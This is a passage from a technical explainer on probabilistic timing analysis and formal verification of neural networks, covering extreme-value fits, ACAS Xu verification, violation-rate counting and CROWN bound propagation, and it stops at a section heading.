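| 7,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 |
| 99,999 | 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.001 |

A designer who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the risk of an overrun by a factor of more than 60 million when reserving 7,000 cycles, but will overestimate it when reserving 1,000. The static limit of 100,000 cycles is correct in both cases. With the shared flag, it is also the only safe budget for anyone who can't accept one overrun in a thousand runs.

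### Fitting a curve to measured runs

Probabilistic timing analysis, which Alan Burns and Stewart Edgar introduced in 2000, aims for a curve that gives, for each time x, an upper limit on the probability that a run takes longer than x. The curve is called the *probabilistic worst-case execution time*, which is confusing because the worst-case execution time is a single number and has no distribution. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean define the curve as an upper limit over all the ways the program may be used. In one of their examples, a program has two paths. The first takes longer than 30 cycles with probability 0.1 and never longer than 40. The second takes longer than 30 with probability 0.05 and longer than 40 with probability 0.01. The curve takes the larger value at each point, 0.1 at 30 cycles and 0.01 at 40, so it holds for any mix of the two paths. In the terms used earlier, it gives an average-case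 guarantee for a whole set of input distributions at once.

Engineers read off the time at a probability they can tolerate, typically somewhere between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁵ per run. Measurements alone don't reach that far. By the 3/N rule, if 3,000 runs all stay below some time, the probability of exceeding it is at most about 10⁻³, with 95% confidence. Most researchers cover the remaining distance with *extreme-value theory*, a branch of statistics long used to forecast floods and insurance losses. (A later section describes similar forecasts for language models.)

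One common version works as follows. The engineers time many runs, check that the data pass certain statistical tests, and keep only the times above a high threshold u. A theorem says that, for a broad class of distributions, the tail above a high enough threshold comes close to a single family of curves. Among the runs that take longer than u, the share that exceed it by more than y is approximately

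(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The engineers fit σ and ξ to the data, check the fit and extend the curve to the probability they need. Another version divides the runs into blocks, keeps the longest time from each block and fits a closely related family.

The result depends heavily on ξ. *Probabilistic Worst-Case Timing Analysis* (Cazorla, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the possible tails with ξ values of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Of the runs that exceed the threshold u, one in a thousand exceeds it by more than 3.7σ, 6.9σ or 14.9σ, respectively. One in 10¹⁵ exceeds it by more than 5σ, 34.5σ or 4,995σ. The largest and smallest of these distances therefore differ by a factor of four at one in a thousand, where there may be data, and by a factor of about a thousand at one in 10¹⁵, where there are none.

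In *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis for Multi-path Programs* (2012), Cucu-Grosjean, Santinelli and colleagues set ξ to zero whenever a statistical test allows it. Some supporters consider this always safe, because a real-time program has a finite longest time and so its tail must end. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean describe a 2017 experiment that compared fitting ξ with setting it to zero on three small programs, using 10⁸ further runs as a check. Estimates with a fitted ξ varied widely and were unreliable, while those with ξ = 0 were only a few percent above the longest observed time. But on artificial data with a positive ξ, setting it to zero gave limits that were too low. A finite longest time doesn't guarantee that setting ξ to zero is safe. For example, the loop above never takes more than 100,000 cycles, but with a shared flag, its probability of exceeding a given time stays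 constant between 1,000 cycles and that limit.

### What the fit assumes

In its original form, the theory requires runs to be independent, so that the time of one run doesn't help predict the time of the next, and identically distributed, so that the probabilities are the same for every run. Later versions allow some dependence between runs if the runs' statistical properties don't change over time. Tests on the data can detect many violations of these conditions.

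A third condition is that the inputs and hardware states in the test must be representative of those in operation, or produce longer execution times. The test data can't show whether this condition holds. Cazorla and colleagues imagine a program whose times cluster around 150,000, 250,000 and 355,000 cycles, each cluster rarer than the one before. If the conditions that produce the last cluster never arise during testing, the fitted curve doesn't account for it, because extreme-value theory provides no information about unobserved events.

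This can easily happen with the loop. When a tester times the loop from start to finish, the theory requires the runs to be independent, but not the passes within each run. With the shared flag, though, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that a test of 1,000 runs would include no slow run and record exactly 1,000 cycles every time.

Even a correct curve can be misleading when applied to several runs in a row. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean describe a program that takes four paths in turn on successive runs, with execution times of about 10, 20, 30 and 40 cycles. A randomly chosen run exceeds 32 cycles with probability 0.25, but a run that follows a 30-cycle run always does. Many control systems can tolerate an isolated overrun but not a long series of them, and the curve alone doesn't give the probability of such a series.

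### Randomized hardware

Caches are among the largest sources of hidden variation in execution time. In a conventional cache, an item's memory address determines the small group of slots, called a *set*, where it can be stored. If too many frequently used items share a set, they keep pushing each other out and the program slows down. Which items share a set depends on the program's layout in memory, and that can change even when engineers only link its files in a different order. Tests on one layout may therefore not be representative of another.

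Supporters of probabilistic analysis proposed hardware that makes some of its choices at random. A randomized cache assigns items to sets at random, with a new assignment for each run, and may also choose at random which item to evict. A randomized bus picks at random among the cores waiting to use it. For smaller effects, such as arithmetic whose speed depends on the operands, the hardware always takes its longest possible time during testing. Measured runs then sample random choices from the same distribution as runs in operation. If an event has probability 0.01 per run, the probability that it never occurs in 1,000 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

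The first case studies were encouraging. In *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis*, Wartel, Kosmidis and colleagues (2013) tried the method on avionics software with Airbus. For five functions on a simulated processor, the probabilistic limits were 0.1% to 3.8% above the longest times observed with a conventional cache. Another case study used software that controls the optics of a space telescope, with randomization in the software instead of the hardware. The limit with a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of being exceeded was about 2% above the longest observed time, while the customary margin is 20%. The result was worse for a rocket-steering program, whose limit at the same probability was 2.2 times the longest observed time.

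In 2014 Jan Reineke objected that random placement creates a new danger. A layout that causes a great many cache misses might occur once in a million runs. A test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss it, even though that is a thousand times a tolerated rate of 10⁻⁹. By the reasoning behind the 3/N rule, a tester needs about 20 million runs to reduce the chance of missing such a layout to 10⁻⁹.

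Defenders replied that one can calculate the probability of harmful layouts and use it to work out how many runs a program needs. The early calculations assumed that a program uses all its data equally often. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean report that when researchers tested these calculations on standard benchmarks in 2017, the calculated number of runs was too low for every benchmark. The resulting curves were trustworthy only down to probabilities between 0.9 and 0.001, depending on the benchmark. A newer method looks for the most harmful collisions, but it ranks them with a heuristic, so it may miss some.

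The two 2019 surveys judge the method differently. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean conclude that no practical solution yet guarantees trustworthy results for realistic programs with random placement. They call the results of a dozen earlier papers questionable, including those of the Airbus study, which Cucu-Grosjean co-wrote. Cazorla and colleagues, who developed much of the method, acknowledge that its results are only as good as the test conditions, but see randomization as the way to make those conditions representative. They also point out that static limits depend on hardware information whose quality nobody can quantify, and that designers of critical systems already plan for occasional overruns, for example with watchdog timers.

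A static limit derived from a wrong hardware model guarantees nothing, but that doesn't make an exceedance probability of 10⁻¹⁵ any better supported. The figure is valid only if a curve fitted to a few thousand runs keeps its shape over another twelve orders of magnitude. Statisticians can put a confidence interval around the fit, but the interval doesn't account for a rare layout that may be missing from the data. Until someone can rule that out, the figure is a heuristic estimate.

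### Several cores at once

On a multicore processor, programs on different cores compete for the bus, the memory and often a cache, so a task's running time depends on what the other cores are running. In a second avionics study, from 2015, running times on a processor with a conventional bus varied by more than a factor of three depending on the load on the other cores. The tools that Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed in 2008 handled only one core.

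One remedy is to time the task alone and add an allowance for interference from tasks on other cores. In a 2017 experiment on four cores, assuming the longest possible delay for every memory request gave limits about 12 times the observed times. Counting only the requests that the tasks on the other cores could make reduced the limits to less than 1.5 times the observed times, but these limits held only for that particular set of tasks.

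Static analysis of such systems is still improving. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) computes tighter upper limits than earlier analyses on the execution time of tasks that share a cache, with little extra computation. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) is an attempt to bound the delay that other cores can add to each memory access.

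Even with a good distribution for each task, engineers must still calculate the probability of a missed deadline when tasks wait for one another. Classical scheduling theory uses a *critical instant*, a release time at which a task waits longest. *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (2025) notes that this idea, like many classical results, doesn't apply directly to probabilities.

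Recent papers report mixed results with extreme-value fits. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a radar system that follows people's movements. Its developers first set time limits by adding 5% to the time that one run in a thousand exceeds. They then fitted tails to 10,000 runs in each operating mode. The resulting limits, at an exceedance probability of 10⁻⁶, were 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds higher, so the 5% margin fell slightly short of that target. Every fitted ξ was negative, which suggests that the tail ends at a finite time. The developers still describe their record of met deadlines as an observation about the tested runs, not a proof. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) rejects such fits for an industrial scan-matching program. Each fit used the slowest 5% of a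 session's 1,000 runs, or about 50, and dependence between runs or a poor fit made the extrapolation invalid.

The choice of threshold is a further weakness, since no definitive rule exists for where a tail begins. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, avoid it by using an inequality that holds for every distribution. If X is the running time and f is a non-negative increasing function, then

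Pr[X ≥ b] ≤ E[f(X)] / f(b),

where E denotes the mean. With f(x) = x this is Markov's inequality. For the 100-pass loop it limits the probability of reaching 100,000 cycles to 1,099/100,000, or about 0.011, however the passes depend on each other. Squaring the times, with f(x) = x², gives 0.0011 in the shared-flag case, close to the true 0.001. On driving software called Autoware, an earlier method based on such powers gave a limit at 10⁻³ that was about twice the longest observed time for one function with a heavy tail. Toba and colleagues replace the powers with functions that level off, so that a few very long runs count for less, and report tighter limits.

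The inequality holds for the true mean, but a tester has only a sample. If 1,000 runs of the loop all miss the flag, every recorded time is 1,000 cycles, and the squared version gives 1,000²/100,000² = 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the true probability. To guard against such underestimates, Toba and colleagues restrict the powers they use, but no restriction can account for a slow run that isn't in the sample.

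## A collision-avoidance network: whether unsafe inputs exist and how many

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to choose one of five advisories for its own aircraft: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified avionics hardware has little memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

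Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Network 2_7, for example, covers a previous advisory of "weak left" and a time of 60 seconds. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The recommended advisory is the one with the lowest score.

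Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/N rule, seeing no failures in that many encounters would limit the failure rate to about 2 in a million, provided real encounters resemble the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out failures altogether. Testing can't do this, because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs and could fail between the tested points.

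They wrote down ten properties. Later papers mostly use the second, which concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, and the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then "clear of conflict" must not have the highest of the five scores, which marks the worst advice. The property applies to the 36 networks used when the previous advisory was a turn.

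### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Reluplex checks the property by searching for an input that violates it. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts by giving every variable a value. It then picks a variable that is outside its allowed range, moves it inside, and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. It repeats this step until every variable is in range or it can show that no solution exists.

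The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, but ReLU is not linear. Reluplex therefore gives each unit two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output. During the search it allows these variables to violate the ReLU relation temporarily and corrects them later, much as simplex corrects a variable that is out of range.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network that computes the same function as f in the two-neuron example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x in [0, 1] gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so the network's output is too low, and the solver raises it to 0.5. The network's output no longer equals the sum of the two units' outputs, so the solver raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, but ReLU(0) = 0, so the solver raises the input to 0.5 as well. This forces x to be 0.5 and the second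 unit's input to be −0.5, which is consistent with that unit's output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so the solver returns x = 0.5.

Repairs alone don't always give an answer, so once the solver has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit passes its input through and one where it outputs zero. The unit is linear in each case. For f, splitting on the first unit has the same effect as splitting the input range at zero, which was enough to prove that f never exceeds 1.5.

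Splitting on all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by tightening the range of each variable during the search. If a unit's input must be positive, the unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the ranges were tight enough that no other unit needed one.

In 2017 this was a large advance, because earlier tools that made no simplifying assumptions could handle only 10 or 20 hidden units. On eight simple test questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Reluplex proved the first property for 41 of the 45 networks, using about 110 hours of computing time, and ran out of time on the other four. It proved two properties about intruders straight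 ahead for all 42 networks to which they applied. For the eighth property, it found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, which weakens its proofs. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but could not guarantee that none affected a result.

Katz and colleagues reported that property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, put the number at 34 of all 45 networks in the family. The lower figure is more plausible, because when they ran the newer verifier α,β-CROWN on a few of the networks, it proved the property for two of the 36, networks 3_3 and 4_2, in 74 and 85 seconds. On three other networks it found a violation in about 8 seconds, while Reluplex had needed 39 minutes on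 average.

Katz and colleagues later decided that the violations were acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The property was stricter than it needed to be, which a verifier cannot detect.

### From one counterexample to a rate

A counterexample proves that a network can fail, but it doesn't show whether the network fails at a single point or across a tenth of the region. Networks 4_9 and 5_8 both violate property 2, and a verifier reports a violation for both. But 4_9 violates the property on 0.15% of the region and 5_8 on 2.20%, about fifteen times as much. Someone choosing between two networks, or checking whether retraining has helped, needs these percentages.

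Marzari and colleagues named the task of counting violating inputs #DNN-Verification, where # is the usual sign for a counting problem. Their *violation rate* is the number of violating inputs divided by the number of allowed inputs, both counted on a fine grid. It is the probability of failure when inputs are drawn uniformly from the region. Real encounters need not follow this distribution, so a violation rate of 2.20% does not mean that the network fails on 2.20% of flights.

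Running an ordinary verifier many times is enough to get an exact count. Given a box of inputs, the verifier looks first for an input that violates the property and then for one that satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the whole box is safe, and if none satisfies it, the whole box is unsafe. If both kinds exist, the algorithm cuts the box in half and starts again on each half. This worked on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, but took over three hours. With five inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours.

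They therefore built CountingProVe, which uses random choices to avoid searching most of the tree of boxes. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, flips a coin to choose which side to keep, and repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, it multiplies the count by 2^s. Each violating input is still in the box after s cuts with probability 1/2^s, so the product equals the true count on average, even if the cuts are badly balanced.

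A single run can still give a result that is much too high, so CountingProVe divides each result by 2^β, for a small number β. By Markov's inequality from the last section, the divided result exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). The tool makes t runs and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if all t results are. The probability of that is at most 2^(−βt), which is 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%, for β = 0.02 and t = 350. The same procedure applied to safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

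For network 2_7, the tool took four hours and returned an interval from 2.35% to 5.22%. Marzari and colleagues call 2.35% a provable lower bound. The theorem behind it is proved, but the number depends on random choices and has up to a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so it is a confidence bound in the terms used here.

### Branch and bound for probabilities

Boetius and colleagues compute limits that can't be wrong in this way. The first section showed the principle on a fixed grid of 32 pieces. Their algorithm decides as it goes where to cut, a strategy known as *branch and bound*. It keeps a list of undecided boxes, which at first contains only the whole input region, and two limits on the probability that the property holds, which start at 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

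1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Compute a range for the network's output on each of them. Any sound method will do. Boetius and colleagues use a linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines and which the next section explains.
3. If the range shows that the property holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower limit. If it shows that the property fails throughout, subtract the probability from the upper limit. Either way, the box is finished.
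4. Cut each remaining box in two and put the halves back on the list.

This example uses f again, with x uniform on [−1, 1] and the property that f(x) is at most 0.9. The property's true probability is 0.9. Interval arithmetic is enough for step 2. Because f is symmetric, after the first round the table lists only the pieces on the positive side, but the limits count both sides.

| Round | Pieces | Verdict | Limits on the probability |
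|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | undecided | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | [0, 1] | undecided | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] | holds; undecided | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1] | holds; undecided | 0.75 to 1 |
| 5 | [0.75, 0.875] and [0.875, 1] | holds; undecided | 0.875 to 1 |
| 6 | [0.875, 0.9375] and [0.9375, 1] | undecided; fails | 0.875 to 0.9375 |

The failure probability is therefore between 0.0625 and 0.125, the same limits as with the grid, but the algorithm has cut the range into 10 pieces instead of 32. The pieces are small near 0.9 and −0.9, where the verdict changes, and large elsewhere. The limits are correct after every round, so anyone can stop the procedure early.

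With several inputs, the algorithm must also choose which side of a box to cut. One rule is to cut the longest side. Another is to try every side with quick interval arithmetic and pick the cut that improves the output range most. The second rule was the better one in practice, but Boetius and colleagues could prove that the limits close in on the true probability only if the algorithm also uses the first rule at regular intervals. (The proof also assumes that the output lies exactly on the threshold with probability zero.)

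The first section compared their limits on the property 2 violation rate of one network, 4_3, with the results of two other tools. The table below adds two more networks. ProVe_SLR computes the rate exactly by repeatedly splitting the region into boxes. ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, also splits the region into boxes, but it runs the network on a few thousand random points in each box instead of computing a range. If all the points are safe, it classifies the box as safe.

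| Network | Exact rate (ProVe_SLR) | Upper limit at 99.9% confidence (ε-ProVe) | Proved limits after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.43%, in 8 h 46 min | 3.61%, in 65 s | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4_9 | 0.15%, in 12 h 21 min | 0.73%, in 20 s | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5_8 | 2.20%, in 4 h 35 min | 4.52%, in 57 s | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

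The developers of ProVe_SLR measured the exact times on faster hardware. After ten seconds, the proved upper limit was already lower than ε-ProVe's on two of the three networks. Branch and bound gave a tighter upper limit in less time on 13 of the 36 networks. So a user of ε-ProVe often gives up certainty without getting a tighter limit.

ε-ProVe has the advantage that it returns a map of the safe boxes and can handle more inputs. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, it finished in about a minute. But at the settings its developers used, its guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each "safe" box to violate the property, which is more than the overall violation rate of network 4_9.

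### What happens with more inputs

The most recent improvement is a better way of choosing the cuts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, run the network on random points in a box and keep mainly those whose output is close to the threshold. They then fit a regression tree, a simple statistical model that predicts a value through a series of tests, such as whether the distance is above 3. Each test is a cut, so the tree divides the box along the places where the verdict changes. The samples are used only to choose the cuts, and a linear relaxation still has to prove the verdict on every piece, so the limits remain proved.

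In April 2026 Li and colleagues reported results on nine ACAS Xu networks. Their method took 47 to 386 seconds and left a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between the lower and upper limits. A rival tool, ProbStar, was slower on every network and left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points. A basic branch and bound, which always cuts the longest side, didn't finish on any of the networks within two hours. It lacks the better cutting rule that Boetius and colleagues use, so its result doesn't show how Li and colleagues' method would compare with theirs. The gaps also can't be compared with those in the table, because Li and colleagues use Gaussian inputs and a different version of property 2. Their version counts an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which makes it the chosen advice, whereas the original counts an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the highest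 score.

The same paper tests a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 hidden units. The proved intervals were 8, 23, 27 and 65 percentage points wide on four combinations of network and property. An interval 65 points wide is of little use, though ProbStar's intervals were wider in all four cases.

A rough calculation shows why a few more inputs make such a difference. The boundary between safe and unsafe inputs passes through every undecided box. With one input, the boundary is a handful of points, and each lies in one undecided box however small the boxes get. With d inputs, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions. If all boxes shrink to half their width, the surface passes through about 2^(d−1) times as many of them, while their total probability only halves. To halve the gap, the algorithm therefore needs about 16 times as many boxes with five inputs and 256 times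 as many with nine. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the factor is about 2⁷⁸³.

The table roughly agrees with this for five inputs. Going from one minute to one hour means 60 times as much computing, which should shrink the gap by a factor of 60^(1/4), or 2.8. On networks 4_3 and 5_8 it shrank by a factor of 2.6. (On 4_9 the factor was 7, so the rule is only a guide.)

Boetius and colleagues tested the limits of their method on census data. A small network predicts from a few facts about a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and the algorithm must decide whether the network satisfies demographic parity between the sexes. The algorithm took less than half an hour with up to seven facts, but did not finish within an hour with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. Network size had little effect. With four facts, the algorithm took about as long for networks of 10,000 units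 as for networks of 10, perhaps because the larger networks had not learned a more complicated boundary.

Verifiers that only have to prove a property for every input can avoid this problem by splitting on the ReLU units, as Reluplex does, instead of on the inputs. This method is harder to use for probabilities, because splitting on a unit cuts the input region along slanted planes. Computing the probability of an irregular piece with many slanted sides takes much more computation than for a box, where it is often just a product.

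### Deciding, counting and sampling

Faster tools have moved these limits, but researchers have also proved general results about how hard each question is. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed violation is easy to check, by running the network on it, and that a fast method for finding violations would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

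The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not C" is 1 − C, and a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds up the y's. With n clauses, the sum reaches n exactly when all of them are satisfied, so anyone who can tell whether the output can reach n can solve the formula. (A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

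Counting the violating inputs is believed to be harder than deciding whether one exists. Marzari and colleagues observe that the translation matches each solution of the formula with exactly one violating input. Counting the violating inputs exactly would therefore also count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, which makes the problem *#P-complete*, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting. Approximating the count to within a fixed factor, such as two, doesn't remove the difficulty. Such an approximation is zero only when the true count is zero, so a fast, deterministic method that always achieved it would also reveal whether any violation exists.

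Yet it is easy to estimate the violation rate if an error of one percentage point is acceptable. Suppose a tester runs the network on N random inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the observed rate differs from the true one by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 99.9%, this gives

N = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 38,000.

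The formula doesn't include the number of inputs or the number of units, so a larger network doesn't require more test runs, although each run takes longer.

Random sampling takes very little compute on ACAS Xu. Marzari and colleagues report in the ε-ProVe paper that a million random runs of network 2_1 took 0.6 seconds and gave a violation rate of 0.75%. By the same inequality, that figure is within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate at 99.9% confidence. CountingProVe had taken four hours on this network to produce an interval from 0.45% to 5.01%, at lower confidence. Even after an hour, branch and bound left a wider gap than sampling did on two of the three networks in the table. When violations are this common, the only reason to use a slower method is to get bounds that are certain or to map where the violations are.

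Sampling can miss violations when they are rare. Suppose a 3-SAT formula has 300 variables and a single solution. On random true-or-false inputs, the corresponding network outputs n with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. A tester who makes 38,000 runs will almost certainly see no violation and report a rate of 0, give or take 0.01. That report is correct, but it would also be correct for a formula with no solution. Estimating the rate can therefore be easy even though deciding whether any violation exists is NP-complete. More runs lower the 3/N limit on the rate but never bring it to zero.

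For property 2 of the ACAS Xu benchmark, CountingProVe gave an interval for the share of inputs that violate the property: 0 to 2.50% on network 3_2 and 0 to 2.54% on network 3_3. Marzari and colleagues list both among the 34 networks that violate the property, but α,β-CROWN had proved that two networks, including 3_3, have no violations.

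## An image classifier: bounding every small change to a picture

The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, but a classifier for small colour photographs has thousands, far too many for a verifier to cut the input region into boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers instead bound the network's output over the whole region at once, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

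Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, which programs rescale from 0–255 to 0–1. A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. It is *locally robust* at a picture x₀ of class y if, for every picture x whose values all differ from those of x₀ by at most ε,

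f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every other class i.

The difference on the left is the *margin* over class i. Researchers usually set ε to 2/255 or 8/255. At 8/255, each colour value can move up or down by as many as eight steps. Such a change is hard to see, but the region contains up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to bound the margin is *interval bound propagation*, which applies the interval arithmetic of the two-neuron example to a whole layer at a time. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write it in terms of centres and widths. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights, and each input x_j lies within r_j of a centre c_j. A unit's value is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight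 is at its lower end. The layer's values therefore lie in a box with

centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. If a unit's range comes out as [l, u], its range after the ReLU is [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The midpoint and half-width of that range go into the next layer.

At the start, c is the picture and every r_j is ε. The classifier is robust at this picture if the final lower limit on the correct class's score is above the final upper limit on every other score. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

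### Two lines around each ReLU

Interval bounds were too loose to prove that f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5 on [−1, 1], because they don't capture that both terms depend on the same x. *Linear relaxation* preserves this dependence by bounding each unit with linear functions of its input instead of two constants. Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CROWN, in 2018.

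Take a unit whose input z lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z through, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Both cases are exactly linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and its graph runs flat from l to 0 and then climbs to the point (u, u). The smallest convex shape around this graph is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its top side gives the upper line,

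ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. CROWN takes α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the two lines.

In the example, both units have the range [−1, 1], so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. The first unit's input is x and the second's is −x, which gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x's cancel, and the lines prove that f never exceeds 1, without any splitting. Intervals gave 2.

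The choice of α matters for g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The second term has a minus sign, so an upper limit on g needs the second unit's lower line:

g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx.

With α = 0 the right side is at most 1, which is exact. With α = 1 it can reach 2, which is worse than the interval bound. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts each α by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. The adjustment can stop at any time, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

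Other verifiers use one line and an error interval for each unit. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such a method, built on shapes called zonotopes, to language models. With a slope of 1/2 for each unit, the method would bound f exactly but put g in [−1.5, 1.5], so the simplest method again gives a tighter bound on g.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the margin:

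1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. To get a lower limit, replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line.
3. Each line depends on a unit's input, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute that sum and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the picture's own values remain.

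This *back-substitution* gives an expression of the form a·x + d, whose smallest value over the region is a·x₀ + d − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). If this minimum is positive for every other class, the classifier is robust at this picture. The lines require a range [l, u] for every undecided unit, so the verifier must first bound the units of each layer, either by the same procedure or by intervals.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

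A layer can turn two numbers x and y into (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, with biases large enough that every ReLU passes its input through. Apart from the biases, two such layers in a row return the original numbers. But interval propagation multiplies the half-width by √2 at each layer, so after ten layers the box is 32 times too wide. Back-substitution gives the exact width because it multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. For two layers, it computes |W₂W₁|r, whereas interval propagation computes |W₂||W₁|r.

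CROWN loses precision only at undecided units. If a unit's input lies in [−r, r], the triangle allows an output of r/2 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. This error widens the ranges in the next layer, so more units there are undecided and their triangles are larger.

Part of the loss is unavoidable for any method that treats units one at a time. The larger of two numbers can be written as

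max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y lie in [0, 1], the true maximum is 1. At x = y = 1 the ReLU's input is 0, but that input can range over [−1, 1], so the triangle allows an output of 1/2 and a total of 1.5. Choosing better lines can't tighten this bound, because the triangle is already the smallest convex shape around a single ReLU. In 2024 Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers, however it is built, gets exact bounds on every box from such relaxations. Matthew Mirman, Baader and Martin Vechev had already proved a stronger limit for interval arithmetic. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a consistent robustness requirement on those points that interval arithmetic can't prove.

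A verifier can overcome this limit by constraining several units jointly or by splitting the problem into cases. If it treats x ≥ y and x ≤ y as separate cases, the output is x in the first and y in the second, and neither exceeds 1. α,β-CROWN uses both methods. It combines α-CROWN with branch and bound on the ReLU units, and the β refers to its method for including each case's conditions in the back-substitution.

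### Training networks that are easy to bound

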